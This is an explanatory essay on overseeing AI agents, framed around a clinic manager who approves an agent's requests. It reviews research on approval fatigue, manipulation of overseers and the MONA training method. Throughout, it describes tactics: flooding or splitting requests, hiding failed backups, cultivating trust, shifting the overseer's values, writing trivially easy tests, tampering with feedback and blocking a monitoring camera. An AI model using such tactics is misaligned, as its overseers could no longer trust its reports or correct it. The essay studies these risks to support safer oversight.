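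*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, supports the view that these users are not simply passive. Users interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work in 50.2% of exchanges. Most of these were corrections after the agent had finished a turn, and outright interruptions made up at most about 5%. Correcting afterwards works well for code that a user can change back, but the clinic's manager would be too late if the agent had already deleted the only good copy of her records.

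### How oversight may wear down the overseer

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the harm lasts longer than one tiring day. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over in the rare emergency when that is most needed. A person who learns a job with an AI from the start may never acquire the skill to take over.

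In the clinic calculation, tiredness lowers the share of requests the manager reads, while lost skill lowers her chance of spotting a bad one that she does read. Sleep would restore her attention but not her knowledge of backups. If her chance of spotting a bad request fell from 80% to 50%, 1.1 bad requests a day would pass even if she read 90% of all requests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train agents on users' approvals, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident, easily skimmed summary than one that raises awkward questions. Training on those approvals produces more summaries that are easy to skim, which users check even less carefully. The clinic's agent learned to bury failed backups through the same selection, but here the behaviour also makes the manager's future ratings less reliable.

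The paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Its support for lost skill includes developers' accounts of their own experience and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which it calls initial evidence. None of this shows that someone who approves an agent's requests for a year gets worse at spotting bad ones.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is compatible with some learning. This would be stronger evidence if users had caught serious mistakes by interrupting,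 but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether they did.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that clearer explanations would solve the problem, and answer that people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong one. Their answer is stronger than the objection, because an explanation is one more thing for a tired overseer to read.

### Asking less often and ranking by risk

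Many developers and governments now favour requiring human approval at chosen points rather than for every action. Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, for example, suggests four triggers for requesting approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and user-set limits.

In the clinic, the manager could read the 36 riskiest of the 120 requests. If both bad requests are among them, an average of only 0.4 bad requests pass, compared with 1.52 when she reads 36 at random. The bad requests would also make up a larger share of what she reads, which should make them easier to notice. But if the ranking leaves one of them out of the top 36, the average rises to 1.2, and if it leaves out both, both pass. The agent must not do the ranking, because it would gain by labelling its own risky requests as routine. It could also split a risky change into steps that each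 look harmless, so the software should rank related requests by their combined effect.

A popular extension of this approach is to relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This takes less of the overseer's attention, but it also turns the tendency to stop reading after a run of good work into official policy. The clinic should count only successes on similar actions, so that an agent can't gain permission to delete backups by choosing a thousand good file names.

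A limit on requests would deal with flooding more directly. If the agent may send only 40 a day and the rest wait, splitting its work only slows it down. But the agent might then pack too much into each request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which sets a natural size for each request. This suits changes that are easy to undo, but for other changes the manager should see the whole unit before the agent carries it out.

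Adding a delay before the manager can press "approve" seems less promising than letting her undo an approval within a few minutes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists forced delays among several remedies that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect in earlier studies. The option to undo is closer to what helped in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, and it takes none of her time when she has nothing to correct.

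### Planting faults for the overseer to find

The clinic's technician could plant a few deliberately bad requests among the real ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests to check whether human approval is real, along with records of how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The software must block the planted requests from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves them. The share of planted requests the reviewer catches measures her scrutiny directly, unlike her approval rate.

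Planted faults may also improve her scrutiny. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues tested whether this kind of method improves detection by having people search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 people, adding displays that always contained a target raised detection of the ordinary rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a reliable rise in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, and not simply from feedback.

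But in another of the experiments, people searched for two letters, and the planted displays didn't help them find a letter that never appeared in those displays. So planted requests with wrong folder names probably wouldn't help the manager notice a real request that switches off encryption. She also has no time to read planted requests. The experiments added one planted display for every three real ones, and at that rate she would have to read 12 fake requests with her 36 real ones.

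Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. The case is therefore stronger for planting a few faults to measure scrutiny than for planting many to improve it.

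Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed test cases could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. A manager who fears a bad score may start rejecting harmless requests to be safe.

### Rotation, second readers and practice

Rotating reviewers can reduce both fatigue and misplaced trust, because a new reviewer arrives rested and has not yet seen the agent be right a hundred times. But she also knows less about the clinic, and may not realise that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of last year's bills. If she can see that her predecessor approved everything, she may start out trusting the agent too.

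A second reader avoids some of that loss. Suppose the manager and the technician each read a random 30% of the 120 requests and each spots 80% of the bad ones she reads. If they work independently and either can block a request, an average of 1.16 bad requests pass, compared with 1.52 for the manager alone. A good ranking lets through only 0.4, with half the work. The gain from a second reader shrinks if each reads less because she expects the other to catch mistakes. Becker and colleagues describe the research on paired searchers as inconclusive.

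Neither remedy brings back lost skill. For that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Once a month, the manager could restore a few patient records from backup herself, following written instructions instead of asking the agent. This would keep her familiar with what a working backup looks like and show her whether the current one works.

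## Changing what the overseer values

Rest, practice and a second reader all help the clinic's manager judge the agent's work by her own standards, but they can't help if the agent has changed those standards. If flattery or fatigue has skewed her rating, more facts and more time would bring it closer to the rating she would give if she were well informed. But if her values have changed, she can read every record, think for a week and still sincerely approve.

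Suppose she has to choose a service to store the clinic's patient records. She scores each service from 0 to 10 for privacy and for cost, with cheaper services scoring higher on cost. She weights privacy at 0.7 and cost at 0.3.

| Service | Privacy | Cost | Rating with privacy 0.7, cost 0.3 | Rating with privacy 0.3, cost 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Private | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

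If a year of the agent's reports reverses the weights she gives to price and privacy, her ratings of the services reverse too. She now picks the cheap service and thinks she used to worry too much about privacy. Her earlier self would have thought that the agent had talked her out of something important. The two selves agree on every fact, and each choice is the better one by the values she held at the time. The approval gap for the cheap service is 2 points by her original values and zero by her present ones.

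The agent can get a higher rating by making the manager's priorities more one-sided, but not by merely reversing the weights, since the best rating it can get is 7.5 either way. A manager who cared only about cost would give the cheap service a 9, and one who cared only about privacy would give the private service a 9, but one who weighed the two equally would give each service 6.5. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) cites a similar worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system that recommends content can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have.

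### Whose values should judge the agent

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which values an AI should serve when it can change them. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. To this they add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the agent. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's total score is

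total = sum over all steps of R_θ(state, action, next state),

and the designer has to decide whose θ to use at each step.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants the AI never to show him any, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to do so. These preferences give two different reward functions. No course of action is best under both, and nothing in the model determines which Bob is right.

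The clinic's agent faces a similar choice over three years. It can run the private service and leave the manager's values alone. Or it can run the cheap service and fill its reports with savings until, from the second year on, she cares only about cost. (Assume its reports can't push her the other way, since savings give it something to report every month and privacy gives it nothing to report until it fails.)

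| Values that judge each year | Private service, values left alone | Cheap service, values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Her values in that year | 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5 | 5.5 + 9 + 9 = 23.5 |
| Her values at the end | 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| Her values at the start | 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5 | 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 16.5 |

If the agent scores each year by the values she holds that year, it can accept a bad first year in return for two easier ones, so changing her becomes worthwhile from the third year. Scoring this way seems natural because she is the one living through each year. Bob's case has the same pattern. He scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile at the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time pursue something close to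 this objective.

Judging the agent by the overseer's final values might seem wiser, since people often understand a decision better in hindsight. It also gives the agent the most freedom to influence her, because her earlier objections are ignored. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to optimizing for final values, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

If the agent is judged by her initial values, it gains nothing by making her care only about cost. But this can also prevent a change she has good reason to make. Suppose the clinic loses half its income in the second year and she decides, unprompted, that cost now matters more. The agent would still favour the private service and would have a reason to talk her out of her new view. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking for her values again every year may not help, because the agent may already have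 kept them from changing.

Judging an agent by a person's initial values can even reward it for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that acts on that ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then dislikes it.

The remaining candidate, agreement, lets the agent do something only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing, under every set of values they could come to hold. Suppose the clinic's present storage scores 6 for both privacy and cost. The cheap service fails because a manager who cared only about privacy would rate it 4, and the private service fails because a manager who cared only about cost would rate it 4. A service that scored 7 for privacy and 6 for cost would pass. If no service passes, the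 agent must keep the present storage. In Bob's case, too, the AI must do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues consider eight objectives. One judges the agent by the values the person would have developed without it. This allows for ordinary change but rules out the agent improving on that change. A stricter version forbids the agent to alter how the person's values would naturally develop, and in most of their examples the agent's only option is again to do nothing. They conclude that every objective either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny and built to expose failures, so they show that each objective can go wrong but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the designer knows a person's values and how they would change, which no real designer does.

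### Education and argument change values too

A rule against changing anyone's values would forbid much that people are later grateful for. A music teacher can give a pupil a love of something he had no interest in, and a friend can argue someone out of a prejudice. Carroll and colleagues accept this objection. They note that good influence may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also show that the influence in a model can look desirable when the same numbers are given a different story, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell teaching from manipulation.

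One reply is that it matters how the manager's values changed. If the agent gave her accurate reasons that she could examine and reject, she has a better claim to her new values than if it praised every saving for a year. This distinction helps in clear cases, but the agent could still give her one true and relevant argument and leave out ninety-nine for the other side.

Another reply appeals to consent. A person who enters therapy to lose a craving wants the change before it happens, so she approves of it by both her earlier and her later values. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can represent such wishes about one's own wishes only indirectly. This reply also works less well for education, because a pupil can't know in advance what he will come to love.

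*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, argues that people have to discover their own values. On this view, an AI should help them clarify what they care about and offer several perspectives, but should not try to instil values, even good ones. However, the choice of which perspectives to include also steers people.

The most useful reply is that an approval-seeking agent benefits from changing the overseer's values, because it gets higher ratings once the overseer's standards suit what it can deliver. People would similarly be suspicious of a teacher whose pay rose whenever her pupils became easier to please, even if her lessons were good. The objection rules out a ban on changing values, but it still allows a weaker rule that the agent should get no credit for the change.

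### Giving no credit for effects through a person's values

Farquhar and colleagues turn that weaker rule into a training method. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their method, a path-specific objective, traces the routes by which an action leads to reward and counts only those that avoid the delicate part.

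They illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short path, because it responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

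In the clinic example, the designer would score the agent's plan for all three years using the manager's current weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The cheap service then scores 16.5 and the private one 22.5, even if the reports change her values. If the clinic loses half its income and she changes her mind on her own, the agent can use her new weights for its next decision, which avoids much of the lock-in of serving her initial values forever.

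Holding her values fixed is the crudest of the three versions that Farquhar and colleagues propose. The designer could also forecast how her values would normally drift, perhaps by studying managers of similar clinics without such an agent. Or the designer could simulate how her values would develop under a different agent that everyone trusts.

None of these versions stops the agent from changing her values by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and none made the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations shifted preferences a little, and an accurate system shifts them more because it shows people the same topics more often. The method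 makes an agent safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and regard it as hard to prove.

Accidental changes in the clinic manager's values could also build up. If the agent reports savings simply because they are easy to measure, the manager may care a little more about cost each year. A designer who takes the manager's current values as the new starting point for each decision accepts every earlier change.

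In practice, the designer also needs to observe or estimate the manager's values and know which effects occur through those values. Beyond a single time step, no ordinary experiment can measure these effects, because nobody can see how the same manager would have developed both with and without the agent's influence. A simulation can provide that comparison, but only if it models her well.

Deciding what counts as delicate is partly a moral choice, and it is difficult when the agent gives advice. For example, the agent's honest explanation of the monthly restore test raised the overseer's rating by correcting one of her beliefs. If the designer treats her beliefs as delicate as well as her values, the agent gets no credit for explaining anything. If the designer treats only her values as delicate, the agent can still gain by changing her beliefs, and someone who spends a year reading only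 about savings may end up with different values too.

### What people rate highly when they hand over moral judgments

A belief is something the manager thinks is true, such as that a supplier had a break-in. An attitude is how favourably she views one thing, such as a supplier or policy. A value is a standard she applies across many decisions. If she has really come to value saving money over privacy, the change should affect choices the agent never mentioned, such as which firm she hires to shred old files. Experiments have measured beliefs and attitudes much more often than values.

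Sharma and colleagues came closest to studying values in ordinary use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without showing the text to human readers. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, that she would hand over her moral judgments to the AI, and that she would hand over decisions or actions that depend on her values. A user who regularly asks whether she is a good person is a moderate case of handing over moral judgments, and one who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance is a severe case.

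Severe cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users who handed over moral judgments nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, often with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. The AI would call a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and tell the user to leave, without asking what she wanted from the relationship.

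These figures measure the potential for harm. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no conversation with signs that a user's moral judgments had become untrue to her values. But they saw each conversation in isolation, so they could detect such a change only if the user said so in that conversation, for example by expressing regret. Someone whose values have changed thoroughly would not regret the change, so this method would miss the cases that matter most here.

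Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to see how people rated such conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only where there were signs that users had made moral judgments or taken actions that went against their values, and those signs often included regret. People seem to give an AI lower ratings for this sort of influence only when they notice it.

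This doesn't prove that the influence caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask an AI for moral verdicts may also be more generous raters. The pattern did hold within each subject area, so it can't be explained only by people rating conversations about relationships higher than conversations about code.

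A further test suggests that a developer's actual training creates a weaker incentive. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment, and generated up to 32 replies to each. A preference model, a kind of reward model, then picked the best reply, having been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The replies it picked took over the user's judgment about as often as the average reply, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much. However, the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could well be worse.

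### How long persuasion lasts

An AI can shift a person's opinion while helping her write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey. If the clinic's manager drafts her privacy policy with the agent's suggestions, she may likewise come to agree with what she has written. But the survey measured attitudes to one topic right after the task, so the shift may have been brief.

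*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, is a much larger study that followed people for months. It compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

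The models seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, their effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, the same as that of debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting the length of the agent's reports might therefore weaken its influence on the manager, but much of that influence would remain.

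In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone for their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The table shows the shift in points among the people who answered.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Right after a conversation, people who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to a children's charity than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

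Most of the change therefore faded after a single conversation. It may not have involved values at all, since people who hear dozens of new claims about a policy can change their minds about it without changing what they care about. As in the e-book experiment, the models were also following instructions to persuade, not seeking approval.

Unlike these participants, the clinic's manager hears from the same agent every working day. A small shift that would otherwise fade could last if the next report renews it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. To find out whether such an agent changes values, researchers would have to follow its overseers for a year or more, compare them with similar people who had no agent, and ask both groups about decisions the agent never discussed.

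## What judging one action at a time removes and what it leaves

A year of reports that teach the clinic's manager to prize savings lowers the agent's approval at first and raises it later. A developer can remove the incentive for this strategy with one-step approval, which means training the agent on each action's own rating and giving no credit for later ratings. This does not discourage a manipulative message that raises its own rating, so the method's value depends on how much manipulation works only through later ratings.

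### The same five ratings under two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the ratings that follow it as well as for its own. At step t, training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …,

where r(t) is the rating at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later ratings count. One-step approval sets γ to zero, which leaves only r(t).

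If the rating covered only what an action had already achieved, the agent would have no reason to order a drive before copying files onto it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore put the foresight into the rating. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on path-specific objectives.) MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. For each action, the agent maximises

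immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. Ordering the drive achieves nothing today, but the manager knows what it is for and rates the order well. The agent can still learn long plans this way, as long as each step makes sense to her.

Suppose the agent sends the manager five messages and she rates each one. If the agent simply does the work, she gives every message a 6. It could instead use the first message to gain her trust, for example by confessing at length to some harmless mistakes. She gives that message a 5 because it wastes her time, but she reads the next four less critically and gives each a 7, although the work is no better.

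| What the agent does | Ratings | First rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Cultivates trust first | 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Plain work with a flattering note in the first message | 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 7 | 31 |

An agent trained on the total of its ratings chooses cultivating trust over plain work, while an agent trained on one rating at a time chooses plain work. The flattering note scores higher than plain work under both objectives.

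Counting later ratings for less is not enough to prevent this. Cultivation gains

−1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴

compared with plain work, which is positive whenever γ is above about 0.52. The developer could instead count a fixed number of ratings in full and ignore the rest. With two ratings, cultivation and plain work tie at 12. With three, cultivation wins by 19 to 18.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result in Theorem 3.1. They draw the agent's decision as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's action affects the present state of the world, each state affects the next, and each state affects the rating given in that state. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In the diagram, a path of arrows then leads from the action, through that thing, to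 something that counts towards the score.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's score includes every later rating, and the action can influence those ratings through later states. The manager's trust next week is part of a later state, so the agent has a control incentive over it. Under MONA, later ratings don't count towards the present action's score, so the agent has a control incentive over the present state, the immediate reward and the present approval, but none over later states or ratings.

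When each action is judged separately, the AI still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of making a human rater think that an action will lead to desirable results. They classify sycophancy as a one-step problem that MONA cannot solve, and recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge better.

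The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. A model may have learned a manipulative habit before this training began, and may keep it if nothing penalises it. An agent can also stumble on a trick that benefits it later because the first step happens to rate well. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Because results can change this erratically with the horizon, they could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of tricks. They still consider finding a trick by accident much less dangerous than searching for one.

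### Which routes need time to pay

An AI could use every manipulation route either to raise its present rating or to prepare for later ratings. One-step approval removes only the incentive to prepare for later ratings.

| Route | Still pays at once | No longer worth a lower rating now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the options | Showing the preferred plan beside two poor ones | Discouraging a rival supplier so that it is missing from next month's list |
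| Making poor work look good | Showing a green tick when the files are unreadable | Persuading the manager to adopt a check that later work will easily pass |
| Selective disclosure | Leaving last night's failure out of the report | Confessing to trivial faults so that later omissions escape notice |
| Framing | Describing the drive only by what it saves | Getting her used to seeing backups as a cost, so that later descriptions work better |
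| Flattery, agreement and emotional appeals | Praising her in the message she is about to rate | Building a friendship over months |
| Relying on trust and fatigue | Sending a risky request at the end of her day | Tiring her out in the morning to get a risky request approved in the afternoon |
| Changing the overseer's values | Very little, since one message rarely changes a standard | Spending a year making her care only about savings |

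Judging one action at a time reduces the incentive to change the overseer's values more than it reduces the incentive for other kinds of manipulation, because nearly all the benefit of changing her values comes later. Some forms of the other kinds would remain, and a developer would still have to deal with them. For example, Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to please simulated users with harmful replies, each of which could earn approval immediately.

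The slow forms of manipulation can also happen as side effects. If a report about savings earns 7 today and a balanced one earns 6, the agent will write about savings to get the higher rating, and the manager's values may still drift over the year. One-step approval gives the agent no reason either to cause this drift or to avoid it. The same is true of wearing her out by splitting work into small requests. She could mark such actions down only if she foresaw their effects.

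An experiment at DeepMind shows the difference between taking an opportunity and creating one. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The world stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could raise its score by moving a block. Moving a block is tampering with the record, not manipulation, but it raises the same question about timing.

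Agents with ordinary training tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents trained on approval one step at a time tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm. These agents grabbed a block, which raised their score, only when they came across one on their way to the apples, and then went back to collecting apples. Similarly, a one-step agent in the clinic would take advantage of a manager who was already tired but would have no reason to tire her.

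### Easy tests and a blocked camera

To compare MONA with ordinary training, Farquhar and colleagues built small settings in which a trick takes more than one step. In one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the program. A second language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program and was scored mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

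Both methods used the same scores, but ordinary training also gave the tests credit for the program's later score. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured scores were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced lower measured scores but better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

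The clinic would have the same problem if the agent designed the trial restore that it later had to pass. Under ordinary training, a successful restore would reward the agent for having chosen one small text file as the trial. Under MONA, the reward for that choice would depend on the manager's opinion of the trial, not on whether the restore later succeeded.

The result depended partly on the model that scored the tests. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, discussed this with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research. If the scorer had looked only at correctness, easy tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and MONA would have given the model being trained no reason to prefer either. Lindner thinks the scorer also slightly favoured thorough tests without being told to, as a human rater might, though the researchers did not test this separately. MONA removed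 the reward for choosing easy tests, and the scorer's mild preference probably led the model to write thorough ones.

The researchers also had to handicap Gemini, which was already good at such problems, so that training could improve it. They told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

The program could still use a one-step trick, which was to list the expected answer to each test. This sometimes happened, and the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long programs. They noticed this trick, which supports their view that one-step tricks are easier to find and fix, but it doesn't show that a busy manager would notice one aimed at her.

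The camera experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead could first block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA, the agent pushed in only one box. When the researchers let it optimise over more steps, it began to block the camera.

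This test gave MONA a nearly ideal overseer. Approval was calculated from how well each situation would turn out for an agent that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera, but a developer who can't recognise that trick would have trouble finding the right horizon.

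Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the result and then tried a less perfect overseer. The first two rows below use previously released MONA data, so they confirm what those data show but do not come from a new training run. For the third row, Heath trained two simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to the trick, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

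| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The agent failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance to carry out a trick that takes several steps. Heath says that with longer training it might learn the task or the trick. The question matters because real systems need a learned stand-in for the overseer.

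### Where one step ends

MONA protects against plans that stretch across several ratings, so the protection depends on how much the agent can do before each rating. If the manager gave one mark for all five messages by adding up her impressions, cultivating her trust would score 33 and plain work 30. The agent would then cultivate her trust again, even though it was still optimising only one rating.

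Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. They concede that this may be a severe limit for a very capable system, and they don't know how severe.

Smaller steps give the manager more to rate, so she tires sooner. She can also learn little about where the plan is going from a tiny step, such as creating an empty folder. She could have a learned model do the extra rating, but it might repeat her mistakes.

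Developers can also bring the longer horizon back without changing the training method. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of the clinic's agent with one-step approval, tries each in a clinic for five messages, and keeps the version with the highest total score. If one version happens to cultivate trust, it scores 33 while the others score 30, so the company keeps it. The company's choice rewards cultivation even though the training algorithm never did. Repeated over many generations, this choice would select for slow manipulation much as ordinary training does.

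Uesato and colleagues point to work by David Krueger and colleagues on the related problem of telling what a system is optimising for when several processes shape it at different timescales. Customers can add another such process. Clinics may renew their contracts with agents they have come to trust, and the supplier may then copy whatever those agents do. A company can avoid part of the problem by using a trial restore that the agents can't influence, instead of managers' total ratings, to choose between versions.

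### Rating before or after the result

A manager can rate an action by foresight, using the results she expects, or by hindsight, after seeing the actual results. MONA relies on foresight, and Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of obtaining it from safest to least safe.

The safest method is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help her finish the task herself, but it is also the most restrictive, because she can approve only plans she could carry out. She can instead estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what it does next. The paper suggests that this will be the right choice in many cases. She could also ask a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders may foresee that a trick will earn a high rating and bet on that rating without revealing the trick.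 Judging the action by a simulated result is closer still to judging it in hindsight, and waiting for the real result amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes, and multi-step tricks came back even though the agent still optimised one step at a time. The example of the five messages may explain why. Suppose the manager waits until the end of the week and rates the first message by how well the week went. She remembers a run of sevens after a cultivating message and rates it 7, but remembers sixes after a plain one and rates it 6. The later ratings now affect the first message's rating through her memory, so the one-step agent learns to send cultivating messages.

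Hindsight does have an advantage against one-step manipulation. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers a simulated result of the AI's advice before they rate it. A manager who sees a simulated fire destroy both the originals and the drive in the cupboard is unlikely to give the drive an 8. Farquhar and colleagues respond that, for systems more capable than people, it will be safer to use foresight and address one-step problems in other ways.

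The better choice probably depends on the agent's job. A chatbot that gives a stranger one piece of advice has little time for slow manipulation, and seeing the result would correct many flattering answers. An agent that works for the same manager all year has more opportunity to shape both the results she sees and her reaction to them. It is better for her to rate that agent's ordinary actions by foresight and leave checks on the results to someone else.

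### Can imagined results fool the overseer?

An overseer who judges an action by foresight can misjudge the imagined result as easily as a real one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training an agent one step at a time therefore doesn't prevent manipulation. As Filan retells his example, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The book she imagines contains propaganda in favour of AI. She approves the paragraph, either because the propaganda persuades her or because she notices only that the book will sell, and training rewards the AI for starting a manipulative plan.

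In the clinic, the outcome depends on what the manager tries to predict. If she rates the first message by correctly forecasting the total of her own next five ratings, she values cultivation at 33 and plain work at 30, so the one-step agent cultivates. If she forecasts how well the clinic's records will be protected, cultivation gets no such advantage. Filan notes that in the extreme case, her approval equals the long-run value that ordinary training would assign to each action, and judging one action at a time becomes the same as ordinary training.

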